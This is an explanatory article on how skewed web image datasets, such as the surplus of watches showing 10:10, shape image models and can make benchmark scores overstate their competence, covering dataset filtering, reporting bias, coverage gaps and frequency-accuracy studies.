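# Skewed web images and misleading competence in AI models

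## How image models learn from web pictures and how they are tested

Image models are computer programs that recognise, describe or draw pictures. They learn mostly from photographs that their builders collect from the web, and those photographs show some arrangements of things far more often than others. Wristwatches are the usual example. In an image search for "watch", most of the dials with hands show ten past ten, according to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* The Naked Watchmaker's *Why Watches in Ads Are Always Set to 10:10* includes a count of Amazon's hundred best-selling men's dress watches, which found only three set to any other time.

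Advertisers usually give two reasons, and both appear in The Independent's *This is why watches are always set to the same time*. Most brands print their logo near the top of the dial, where hands at 10:10 frame it and hands at 12:05 would cover it. Hands at 4:40 would also leave the logo clear, but they droop, and a marketing head at the watchmaker Ulysse Nardin preferred raised hands because they look like a smile. Not everyone in the trade accepts the smile. In NPR's *It's 10:10. Do You Know What Time That Is?* (2014), Giorgio Galli, the design director of Timex, rejected it and said that the position simply gives the best view of the whole dial. (Timex keeps to the same time even in pictures of digital watches, which have no hands to arrange.)

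In *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches*, Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017) tested the idea that 10:10 appeals to people because the hands resemble a smile. They photographed twenty watches at 10:10, 11:30 and 8:20 and showed all sixty pictures to 46 people, who rated how pleasant each watch made them feel and how likely they were to buy it. People felt more pleasure when the watches were set to 10:10 than at either other time. They were also more inclined to buy watches set to 10:10 than to 11:30, but the difference between 10:10 and 8:20 just missed statistical significance. The effect was modest, since on average people still did not want any of the watches. In a second experiment, 23 people compared the dials with drawn faces and found 10:10 very similar to a smiling face and 8:20 very similar to a sad one.

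That is decent evidence that viewers like 10:10, but weaker evidence that they like it because it resembles a smile. If resemblance to a face explained the ratings, the sad-looking 8:20 should have lowered them, but it did no worse than 11:30. The pleasure scale also used smiling and frowning figures, which may have nudged people towards judging faces. Familiarity could also play a part, as people have seen 10:10 in advertisements all their lives. Karim and colleagues answer that familiarity cannot explain how the custom began, because watch advertisements of the 1920s and 1930s almost always showed 8:20, and 10:10 took over in the 1950s. This history is also evidence against keeping the logo visible as a full explanation, because 8:20 leaves the logo clear too.

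A marketing habit has filled the web with pictures of watches set to about 10:10, and the reason for the habit hardly affects what an image model learns. An ordinary dial can show 720 different times to the minute. Each is a *configuration*, meaning one particular state or arrangement of a thing in a picture, like the pose of an object or the number of an animal's legs. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) describes the datasets behind current models as highly biased towards times such as 10:10. The paper illustrates this with pictures from an internet search, but search results and shop bestseller lists only hint at how often each time appears in a training set.

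### Where the pictures come from

A scraped image-text dataset is a very large collection of pictures from web pages, each paired with text that appeared beside it. The best-documented one is LAION-5B, which its makers used to train open models and which also supplied the training pictures for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with alt-text, the short description that a page can carry for people who cannot see the picture. They downloaded those images and discarded any with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. Then they used an existing model to score how well each text matched its picture, and dropped the poor matches. This filtering reduced about 50 billion images to 5.85 billion pairs.

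The surviving captions often contain little detail. A picture that comes up for the query "a dog rolling in the snow at sunset" has the caption "sun snow dog". The procedure also doesn't check how often a configuration occurs. A shop photograph with the alt-text "men's steel watch" would pass every filter, and so would the next thousand like it, even though the alt-text doesn't mention the time on the dial. Many duplicates also got through. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B.

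OpenAI made more effort to include a variety of subjects when it collected the 400 million image-text pairs used to train its model CLIP. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the company collected pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 search queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query. The cap stops any one subject from dominating the dataset. However, the *training distribution*, which is how often each kind of picture occurs in the data a model learned from, can be fairly even across subjects and still be lopsided within every one of them. For example, the cap does not balance the times shown on the dials in pictures of watches.

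### Three kinds of model

A *contrastive image-text model*, of which CLIP is the standard case, learns to match pictures with captions. It has two parts: an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, sets out the training step. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, scale every vector to length one, and compute the similarity $S_{ij}$ between picture $i$ and caption $j$ as the product of their vectors divided by a learned constant $\tau$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is for picture $i$

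$$-\log \frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(S_{ij})}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of all those in the batch. If there are three captions, and a picture's similarity is 3 to its own caption and 2 and 1 to the others, the right caption gets a probability of about 0.67 and the loss is about 0.41. Raising the first similarity or lowering the other two reduces the loss. Training also does the same calculation from captions to pictures and averages the two losses. *Generative Models* (2026) stresses that this trains the model only to match pictures with captions. If no caption in the batch mentions the time, telling 10:10 from 4:35 does very little to reduce the loss.

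A *vision-language model* takes pictures and text and answers in text. It usually joins an image encoder to a language model, which writes by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. A small connecting network translates the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process like words. In LLaVA, an open model that Vo uses as an example, the builders kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and first trained only the connector, using captioned pictures. They then trained the connector and part of the language model on instructions and questions about pictures, paired with good answers. Many open models borrow CLIP's encoder in this way, according to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025). Web pictures can therefore shape such a model twice, through the borrowed encoder and through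 the captioned pictures. Other builders train more of the model from scratch. Training in *From Pixels to Words* (2026) begins with about 20 million image-text pairs from the web, moves to a broader mixture of text, pictures and video, and ends with about six million instruction examples.

A *text-to-image model* draws a picture from a written request. Most current ones learn by repairing damage. During training a program adds random noise to a picture (usually to a compressed version of it, which is cheaper to handle), and the model has to work out what the noise was, with the caption as a clue. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, write the error as

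$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy picture at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption in numerical form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's guess. To draw something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, steered by the request. Some newer models use a close relative called flow matching, in which the model learns which way to move from noise towards a picture. In either case the training pictures supply whatever the caption leaves out. The makers of *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training such models, also blanked the caption a tenth of the time, which is standard practice: the model learns to draw without a request as well as with one, and comparing the two lets it follow requests more closely.

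### Benchmarks, accuracy and fine-tuning

A *benchmark* is a standardised test for comparing AI systems. For an image model that reads clocks, it might consist of a thousand photographs with the correct time for each. The result is usually an *accuracy score*, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so 870 correct readings out of 1,000 give a score of 87%. The score is an average over whichever pictures the test's builders chose, and by itself it does not show which ones the model got right.

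Test scores also depend on what counts as correct. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image generators for pictures of three clocks at stated times and accepted a minute hand within five minutes of the target and an hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. When current models were given the times in digits, about a third of their pictures had all three clocks right. For the same pictures, the share fell to 19% when both limits were halved and both of the AI systems that read the clocks had to find each hand within them.

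*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a general model to one job, and researchers use it to find out whether a model fails because it has seen too few examples. Fu and colleagues ran such a test on a version of GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI. They generated clock pictures covering all possible times and tested the model on 150 random ones. Its answers were scattered far from the correct times. After fine-tuning on other pictures from the same collection, most of its answers on unseen clocks were close to the correct time. The unseen clocks came from the same generator as the training clocks, so the improvement applies to clocks of that design, and real photographs vary much more.

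### The claim and where it can fail

The case against trusting image models' scores has four premises:

1. Web images, and the training sets that people build from them, show some configurations far more often than others.
2. Models absorb this skew, and lean towards the common configuration in what they answer or draw.
3. Tests often over-represent the same configurations.
4. Scores on such tests can therefore overstate what a model is able to do.

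Each premise can fail separately, and a clock is enough to see how.

Developers can rebalance web data or add synthetic images before training a model. The training data in *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) include about 85 million image-text pairs balanced by concept, and *MONET* describes a text-to-image model trained on a mixture that was 75% synthetic. Either choice changes the training distribution, but it may not change the share of clocks showing 10:10. Balancing concepts can leave the times on the dials unchanged, and synthetic images can reproduce the biases of the model that generated them. Many other subjects have no pose that advertisers favour, so the skew in their images may be slight to begin with.

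A model does not necessarily reproduce a skew in its training pictures. Cazzaniga found that when the request named no time, 67% of the pictures from 52 models showed all three clocks at 10:10, yet on a second platform the model Ideogram 4.5 drew only 2 of its 54 dials that way. Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily establish the cause of such a difference. The cause could be the pictures, later training, or software that rewrites the request before the model receives it (Cazzaniga switched that feature off for Ideogram on the second platform).

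A test can also avoid the skew by design. Güzelant and colleagues asked for clocks showing each of the 48 quarter-hours on the dial, with twenty differently styled requests for each. They counted a clock as correct only if both hands were within 6 degrees of the right position, which is one minute of movement for the minute hand and twelve minutes for the hour hand. A model that always drew 10:10 would score zero, because the nearest time tested, 10:15, puts the minute hand 30 degrees further on.

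A skewed test may give a fair score even for a model trained on skewed pictures. A model can lean towards 10:10 when a picture of a clock is blurred and still read a sharp picture of 4:35 correctly. The surplus of 10:10 photographs in the test then distorts the score only a little, because the model would have done about as well on other times. Similarly, a model that fails on 4:35 may be bad at judging angles or may confuse the hour and minute hands, in which case the shortage of 4:35 in its training pictures is at most part of the reason.

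## Why web images show a narrow part of the world

A working clock shows each of the 720 times on its dial for the same amount of time. If people photographed clocks at random moments, each time would appear about equally often, so any large surplus of 10:10 on the web comes from human choices. Other skews exist in the world itself. Nearly every dog has four legs, so even a representative sample of dog photographs would include very few dogs with three.

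A picture enters a training set only if someone takes it, someone puts it online, someone writes text to go with it, and it passes the dataset builders' filters. Each of these four selections can make common configurations even more common.

### From the world to the dataset

People take most of their photographs while they are awake. *What Time Tells Us?* (2025), a paper on estimating the time of day from a photograph, notes that few of the training pictures come from the hours between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. Photographers also tend to shoot from eye level with the subject the right way up, and they wait for the finished thing: a baker photographs the cake, seldom the batter. (Those last habits are everyday observations, not measurements.)

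What people then upload depends on what a website is for. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) compared three large image collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; Conceptual Captions (CC), from the wider web; and DataComp, from Common Crawl. The Flickr pictures tend to show landscapes, streets and groups of people. DataComp has more single objects and graphics on plain backgrounds, and the fewest different objects per picture. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) found that shops are among the most common kinds of website in DataComp's raw material. This helps to explain the difference, because a shop selling a watch has good reason to show it new, undamaged and arranged to look its best.

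The next selection step removes pictures without usable text. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images with alt-text, 10.9% had an uninformative entry such as "blank". Dataset builders start from images with alt-text, so images without it are never included. Many site owners write alt-text mainly to attract search engines. This probably favours pages with something to sell.

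LAION-5B's and DataComp's builders then used a model called CLIP to filter out images with poorly matched captions. Hong and colleagues reran this step on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool and kept the best-scoring 30%, as its builders had. In a sample of the captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. English captions rose from about a third of the pool to roughly 57% of the pairs kept (0.355 × 0.48 ÷ 0.30), which is unsurprising, since CLIP learned from English captions. Pictures from stock-photo sites, which sell polished images to advertisers and publishers, passed more often than pictures from any other category of website, by 20 percentage points.

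A filter can also make a dataset resemble the images its builders took as a standard of quality. DataComp's builders favoured pictures similar to those in ImageNet, an older labelled dataset, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is why so many DataComp pictures show one object in the middle of the frame. The filter for another dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, keeps only pictures that a model scored at least 4.5 for visual appeal. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that this model gives high scores to pictures from websites where independent artists and photographers show their work.

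### What people leave out of captions

*Reporting bias* is the tendency to mention what is notable and leave out what is usual, obvious or unasked. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which hold that people try to say as much as the listener needs, but no more, and to stay relevant. Someone posting a photograph from a match writes that they are at the game, not that 37 people are standing behind a field. By the same logic, a watch seller gives the brand, case size and strap, but not the time shown on the watch, which buyers don't need to know.

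Captions leave out much of what a picture shows. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) looked at 500 Flickr pictures in which annotators had labelled nearly everything visible. On average, the pictures contained about eight main objects, and each caption mentioned 2.7 of them.

Kamath and colleagues measured the gap for relations and numbers. They searched the captions of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, for keywords such as "right of", then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to see whether the caption really described something of that kind in the picture. ("Right of way" matches the search but says nothing about position.)

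| Kind of information | Captions containing a keyword | Estimated share that really express it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Before and after | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column is rough because it is based on only 100 checks per row. Even on a generous reading, though, all the position words together are far less common in these captions than the single colour word "black", which occurs in 3.2% of them.

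Annotators' instructions affect what they mention in captions. Kamath and colleagues compared captions written under different instructions for the same photographs from a dataset called COCO. Two newer sets of instructions produced two to three times as much language about number and position as COCO's own. So the pictures contained this information, but people had left it out because the task didn't call for it.

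Reporting bias can even make the rarer case look more common. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because everyone expects yellow, so anyone who estimated banana colours from captions would conclude that most bananas are green. Counting clock times from captions might similarly turn up many midnights, because people mention midnight, but hardly any of the product photos showing 10:10.

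### Counting objects and counting configurations

To find out how often something occurs in a dataset of this size, researchers usually either search the captions for its name or run an image tagger, a model that lists the things it detects in a picture. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did both for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, across several training sets. They reduced the words in each caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them, ran a tagger called RAM++ on the pictures, and counted a concept as present when both methods found it.

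In LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, 5% of captions had no concept in common with their pictures. In a 15-million-picture part of YFCC, 36% had none. Tagging the pictures catches objects that the captions omit, but it adds the tagger's mistakes. Counting only objects that appear in both the caption and the tags gives cleaner counts, but it misses every object that people didn't name.

The counts themselves were very uneven. More than two-thirds of the concepts were so rare as to be almost negligible, forming a *long tail* of things that each occur seldom. The datasets also had similar favourites, although their builders had chosen pictures in quite different ways: between pairs of datasets, the correlation in how often each concept occurred ran from 0.63 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. (Udandarao and colleagues went on to relate these frequencies to models' accuracy.)

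Caption search and tagging both fail for configurations, such as the time a clock shows. A caption search for "10:10" would return timetables and Bible verses and miss nearly every watch that shows that time. A tagger gives the same "clock" tag to a clock at 10:10 and a clock at 4:35. Counting the times shown would require a program that finds each dial and reads the hands. If that program were itself biased towards 10:10 on hard pictures, it would overcount that time.

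No one appears to have published a count of the times that clocks show in a large web dataset. Cazzaniga writes only that training photographs "presumably" share the advertisers' habit of showing 10:10, and adds that his experiment does not identify where the models' preference comes from. The closest available figures are for AI-generated images. Güzelant and colleagues found that 10:10 was the most common time in the output of four image generators, at between 26% and 48% of the readable clocks, although the prompts asked for a variety of times. Those shares don't measure how often web images show 10:10, because a model may produce a common time more often than its training images do or, like Ideogram on one platform, hardly produce it.

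The share of training-set clocks that show 10:10 would not be hard to measure. AI models could classify the clocks, since two of them agreed on 96% of dials in Cazzaniga's main study, though these were generated pictures of three clocks in a row, which are easier to read than most web photographs. People could also do it by hand, and a random sample of 1,000 legible clocks would be enough to estimate the share to within about three percentage points. Until someone does this, there is only indirect evidence, which makes a large surplus of 10:10 very likely but doesn't establish whether the share is 30% or 90%.

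### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

Other researchers have looked for skew without deciding in advance what to count. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a game called "Name That Dataset" and trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets a picture came from. The classifier did significantly better than chance, which would not have been possible if every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world.

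Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, CC and DataComp, which are far larger and supposedly more varied than the 2011 datasets. They trained a modern neural network on a million pictures from each. The network identified the right source for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

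As a control, Liu and He drew three pretend datasets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. When the datasets were small enough, the network could memorise which picture came from which, but on new pictures it scored about 33%, the same as guessing. To tell the real datasets apart, then, the network must have found features that pictures from one source tend to share.

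Those features may be unrelated to what the pictures show. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that image encoders register how a file was compressed and which camera took the picture, as well as its content. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) proposes that encoders learn these traces because they correlate with particular subjects in the training data. Liu and He had tried to rule out such clues by blurring the pictures or adding noise, and most of the accuracy remained.

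Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that those measures missed an important clue, the original size of the picture. The three collections differ in their typical picture sizes, and resizing every picture to one standard size leaves faint marks that depend on its original size. They gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and each classifier assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Classifiers trained only on the difference between each picture and a resized copy of it scored 88–89%, slightly better than classifiers trained on the pictures themselves. The texture test is more convincing, because a difference image still contains the outlines of things.

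To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou replaced the classifier with a program that sorted the pictures into three groups by similarity, without being given their sources. At best, the groups matched the datasets for 46.95% of pictures. That probably understates the difference in content, because sorting into three groups picks up only the broadest contrasts. A dataset with twice as many clocks as the others would not form its own group. Zeng and colleagues had earlier trained a classifier only on descriptions of the pictures written by a vision-language model, which should remove most traces of the image files. The classifier identified the correct dataset 64% of the time with short descriptions and 66% with long ones. The datasets do differ in what they show, but by less than the 84.7% accuracy suggests.

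The game's bigger limitation as a test of narrowness is that it compares datasets only with one another, not with the world. In Liu and He's control, three samples of YFCC are impossible to tell apart, however heavily YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes. Likewise, if watches show 10:10 equally often in YFCC, CC and DataComp, the time on a dial does not help identify the source, so the skew does not affect the score. A high score therefore shows that the datasets differ, but a low score would not rule out that they are all skewed in the same direction.

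### Which countries the pictures show

An outside standard does exist for geography. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took English captions mentioning any of twenty everyday subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens, from the datasets CC, DataComp and Re-LAION (a cleaned-up release of LAION-5B). A language model picked out the place names and matched them to countries using a geographical database. A separate classifier discarded pictures that didn't show the subject.

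The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, while all of Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share closely followed the size of its economy, with a correlation of 0.82. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that this association was also positive in five image-text resources. The correlation with income per person was only 0.22 in Re-LAION, so the skew is mostly towards countries with large total economies rather than high individual incomes.

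Basu and colleagues also compared Re-LAION with real-world statistics for eight of the subjects, such as the number of cars or hotels in each country. On average, a third of countries (33.8%) had less than two-thirds of the expected share of pictures, and nearly as many had more than one and a half times the expected share. Countries with more pictures did not always have more varied ones. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are more alike, with many mountains, scenic views and bridges.

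Reporting bias affects these figures too. More than half of the captions named no place, and the share varied by subject. In Re-LAION, it was 20% for flags and 83% for kitchens. The results describe only pictures whose captions give a location, and people may be less likely to name a country when they are at home in it. The counting method also matters. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) searched captions for country names and found that China came first and the United States third. One likely reason is that captions from the United States often name a city or state instead, which such a search misses. Only 23% of the pictures with "China" in the caption showed a person, so many of them may have shown goods.

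Language explains part of the pattern. South America accounted for 26.4% of Re-LAION's Spanish captions, so a filter that favours English also changes which countries remain. Hong and colleagues observed this with the CLIP filter, which removed a larger share of pictures from websites with non-Western country domains than from Western ones. When they looked at English text alone, the difference shrank and sometimes disappeared. They caution that CLIP may not be the whole cause, because some sites have better alt-text than others.

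In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) report that filtering image-text pairs with models such as CLIP reduces the cultural diversity of the data, and that this remains a problem even at the scale of 100 billion pairs. They assembled that many pairs at Google DeepMind with no quality or language filter, and for comparison used CLIP to select 5 billion pairs with English text.

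Another comparison in the same paper suggests why builders might not notice the loss. One model was trained on 100 billion different unfiltered pairs once each, and another on a tenth of them ten times each, so both had the same amount of training. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, the first model named the right country for 41.7% of pictures and the second for 35.9%. The larger dataset brought no significant improvement across standard tests such as ImageNet, which Wang and colleagues describe as Western-centric. But Hong and colleagues point out that builders use ImageNet results, among others, to choose their filters. A builder who relied on these results could discard much of the less familiar material and see hardly any change in the score.

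## Rare cases, missing cases and what each does to accuracy

A lopsided dataset may contain every configuration but in very unequal numbers, or it may lack some configurations altogether. Collecting more pictures from the same sources gradually helps with rare configurations, but not with ones those sources never supply.

Suppose that a dataset holds $N$ pictures of clocks and that $N_c$ of them show configuration $c$. The shares $p(c) = N_c/N$ make up the training distribution over configurations. *Imbalance* means that these shares are very unequal, and a simple measure of it is the largest share divided by the smallest one above zero. *Coverage* is the fraction of all possible configurations for which $N_c$ is at least one. Here are four imaginary datasets of 1,000 clock pictures, in a simplified world where clocks can show only four times:

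| Dataset | 10:10 | 1:50 | 4:35 | 8:20 | Imbalance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and complete | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1 | 100% |
| Skewed but complete | 970 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 97 | 100% |
| Even but incomplete | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Skewed and incomplete | 990 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 50% |

A single picture of a time is hardly enough to learn from, so *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) sets a minimum count and treats anything below it as uncovered. It suggests about 30, a rule of thumb from statistics. By that standard, the skewed but complete dataset covers only 10:10. A dataset ten times as large with the same proportions would have 100 pictures of each rare time and cover all four, but its imbalance would still be 97.

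Rare configurations can also be missing from a small dataset by chance. If one clock picture in 100,000 on the web shows a certain time on a certain dial, a random sample of 100,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of a million will almost certainly contain some, but no sample, however large, will contain a configuration that nobody photographs.

### Wrong labels and changed conditions

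Rare and missing cases are separate problems from wrong labels. If someone captions a picture of a clock at 4:35 as "ten past ten", the picture still shows 4:35, so the error doesn't change which times the dataset shows or how often. A badly skewed dataset can also have entirely correct captions.

A change of conditions after training is different again, because it is a mismatch between the training data and the pictures that a model meets later. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write both as mixtures of groups:

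$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

Here $P_g$ describes what the pictures in group $g$ look like, $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training data, and $\beta_g$ is its share of the pictures the model is shown later. A group might be all the pictures of clocks at 4:35. Imbalance means the $\alpha$ values are unequal, and a coverage gap means one of them is zero. Conditions change when the $\beta$ values differ from the $\alpha$ values, as when a model trained on shop photographs has to read station clocks. (The pictures within a group can also change, for instance with a new camera, but $P_g$ stays fixed here.) Conditions could therefore change for a model trained on evenly spread times, and they would stay the same for a model trained mostly on 10:10 if people only showed it shop photographs.

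The same skew can also cause different kinds of problem depending on the task. If a model has to read the time, too many pictures of 10:10 give it too many examples of one answer, which Yang and colleagues call "class imbalance". If it only has to recognise clocks, the time is a side feature, and they call the skew "attribute imbalance". They treat side features that never occur in training as a separate problem. When they compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, the methods improved results for some kinds of mismatch but not others, so a remedy for rare cases may not help with missing ones.

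### Gaps between familiar values

Pictures of clocks differ in more than the time shown. With 720 times, 10 hand shapes, 20 dials and 5 camera angles, there are 720,000 combinations, and 30 pictures of each would come to 21.6 million. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, call the full set of combinations the *concept space*, written $C_1 \times C_2 \times \dots \times C_k$ for $k$ properties. The combinations that occur in the training data are the *training support*.

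A dataset can contain every value of every property and still lack many combinations:

| | White dial | Black dial |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | 500 | 0 |
| 4:35 | 0 | 500 |

Half of the combinations of time and dial colour are missing, and a model could get every training picture right by looking at the colour of the dial and ignoring the hands. Checking the times alone or the dials alone would not reveal the gap, because each is perfectly balanced.

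Asudeh and colleagues search for such gaps with patterns in which an X stands for "any value". The pattern (4:35, X, black, X) matches every picture of 4:35 on a black dial, whatever the hands look like and whatever the camera angle. If no picture matches it, none will match a narrower pattern, so they report only the broadest gaps. They also have a person set aside combinations that cannot occur or hardly ever do, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. For clocks, that person would set aside an hour hand exactly on 3 with the minute hand on 6.

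Most possible combinations seem to be missing from web data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, drew up a grid of nouns and adjectives from LAION-400M, and most of its cells were empty. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. The grid probably exaggerates the gaps, since people leave a lot out of captions, and some of the pictures must show tiny seats that their captions don't mention.

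### How accuracy rises with frequency

Udandarao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of what rarity costs, by comparing their counts of 4,029 concepts in captions and pictures with how well models handle them. The concepts came from 27 existing tests: the class names in 17 classification tests, and the nouns in the captions or requests of two retrieval tests and eight image-generation tests. (In a retrieval test, a model has to find the picture that belongs to a caption, or the reverse.)

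The researchers counted how often each concept appeared in five training sets, which ranged from about three million image-text pairs to 400 million. Then they tested ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models, including several versions of Stable Diffusion. The CLIP models classified pictures "zero-shot", meaning without further training on the classes in the test. A program writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and chooses the one that CLIP matches most closely to the picture.

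Average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f,$$

where $f$ is the number of training pairs that contain the concept, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in frequency thus adds the same number of percentage points, $b$.

Suppose that $b$ is 10 and that a model scores 40% on a concept with 1,000 training pictures. It would need 10,000 pictures to reach 50%, 100,000 to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%. The next 10 points would take nine million more pictures. This pattern can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. With the same invented numbers, a model trained on a million pictures of one concept and 1,000 of another would average 55% across the two. If those 1,001,000 pictures were split equally, it would score about 67% on each.

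Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises only because a training set with more pictures of a concept is more likely to include some that closely resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million image-caption pairs most similar to the tests from a dataset of 200 million and examined models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially overall but still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. They found the same relation in models trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, so it isn't limited to web pictures.

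The evidence is weaker for image generators because the main results use an automatic score for how attractive a picture is, and an attractive picture can show the wrong thing. But human ratings and automatic scores for how well the pictures matched the requests showed similar trends.

These controls don't establish how much adding pictures of a rare concept would improve accuracy, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, with 130,000 pictures spread evenly among them. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But the concepts include the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which most people would struggle to name even if they had seen many snakes and birds. The gap also narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about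 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a similar relation by counting captions alone. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each concept, searched the captions for all of them, and used another language model to discard false matches, such as "tiger shark" for the tiger. CLIP's average accuracy across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet was up to 80%, but its accuracy was below 10% on more than ten of them, including the night snake. OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V also failed to recognise this snake, and the image generator DALL-E 3 failed to draw it.

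Rare words cause part of the problem. "ATM" occurs ten times as often as "cash machine" in LAION's captions, and CLIP recognised the machines better when Parashar and colleagues used "ATM". The model and the test pictures were the same for both names, so a shortage of training pictures can't explain the lower score with "cash machine".

Capping the number of pictures per search query, as CLIP's builders did, still leaves a long tail of subjects with few pictures, because a cap cannot add pictures of rare subjects. For MetaCLIP, a later model with the same cap of 20,000, the average query matched only about 1,200 pictures, and more than half of the queries matched fewer than 50.

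All of these counts are of things that have names. Nobody has counted how often each clock time appears, so nobody has plotted accuracy against frequency for clock times. It is reasonable to guess that models do poorly on 4:35 because it is rare, as they do on the night snake, but the frequency studies did not test this.

### Why CLIP withstands imbalance better than ordinary classifiers

An ordinary image classifier learns to assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that how often a class appears in the training data affects such a classifier's accuracy on that class more than it affects CLIP's. CLIP also showed little tendency to over-predict common classes.

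CLIP is less biased towards common classes than an ordinary classifier, partly because of how it trains. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all the classes, so a picture of a rare class always competes with all the common ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the current batch. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains only about 600 of them, and the strongest competitors are often absent. Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving an ordinary classifier a small random selection of classes at each training step. Its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained with equally simple captions. More descriptive captions and larger datasets made CLIP even more robust.

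This protection has limits. When Wen and colleagues cut each rare class to a single picture in a dataset of about 450,000, a CLIP model trained from scratch also failed on those classes. It did far better with the text encoder of a fully trained CLIP model, which had already learned about them elsewhere. Wen and colleagues also suspect that rarity harms models that generate text or pictures more than it harms CLIP. The protection works through captions, so it doesn't correct the imbalance in the times shown on watches, which captions seldom mention.

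Parashar and colleagues report a strong correlation between frequency and accuracy, while Wen and colleagues report a weak one, even though both studied ImageNet classes and models trained on LAION. This is probably because Parashar's team, like Udandarao's, grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged their accuracy, which smooths out the differences within each group. Wen's team compared individual classes. Frequency can predict the average accuracy of a hundred concepts well but the accuracy of any one of them poorly. Some classes are harder than others, and ImageNet even has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which more pictures would not help a model tell apart.

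### New combinations of familiar things

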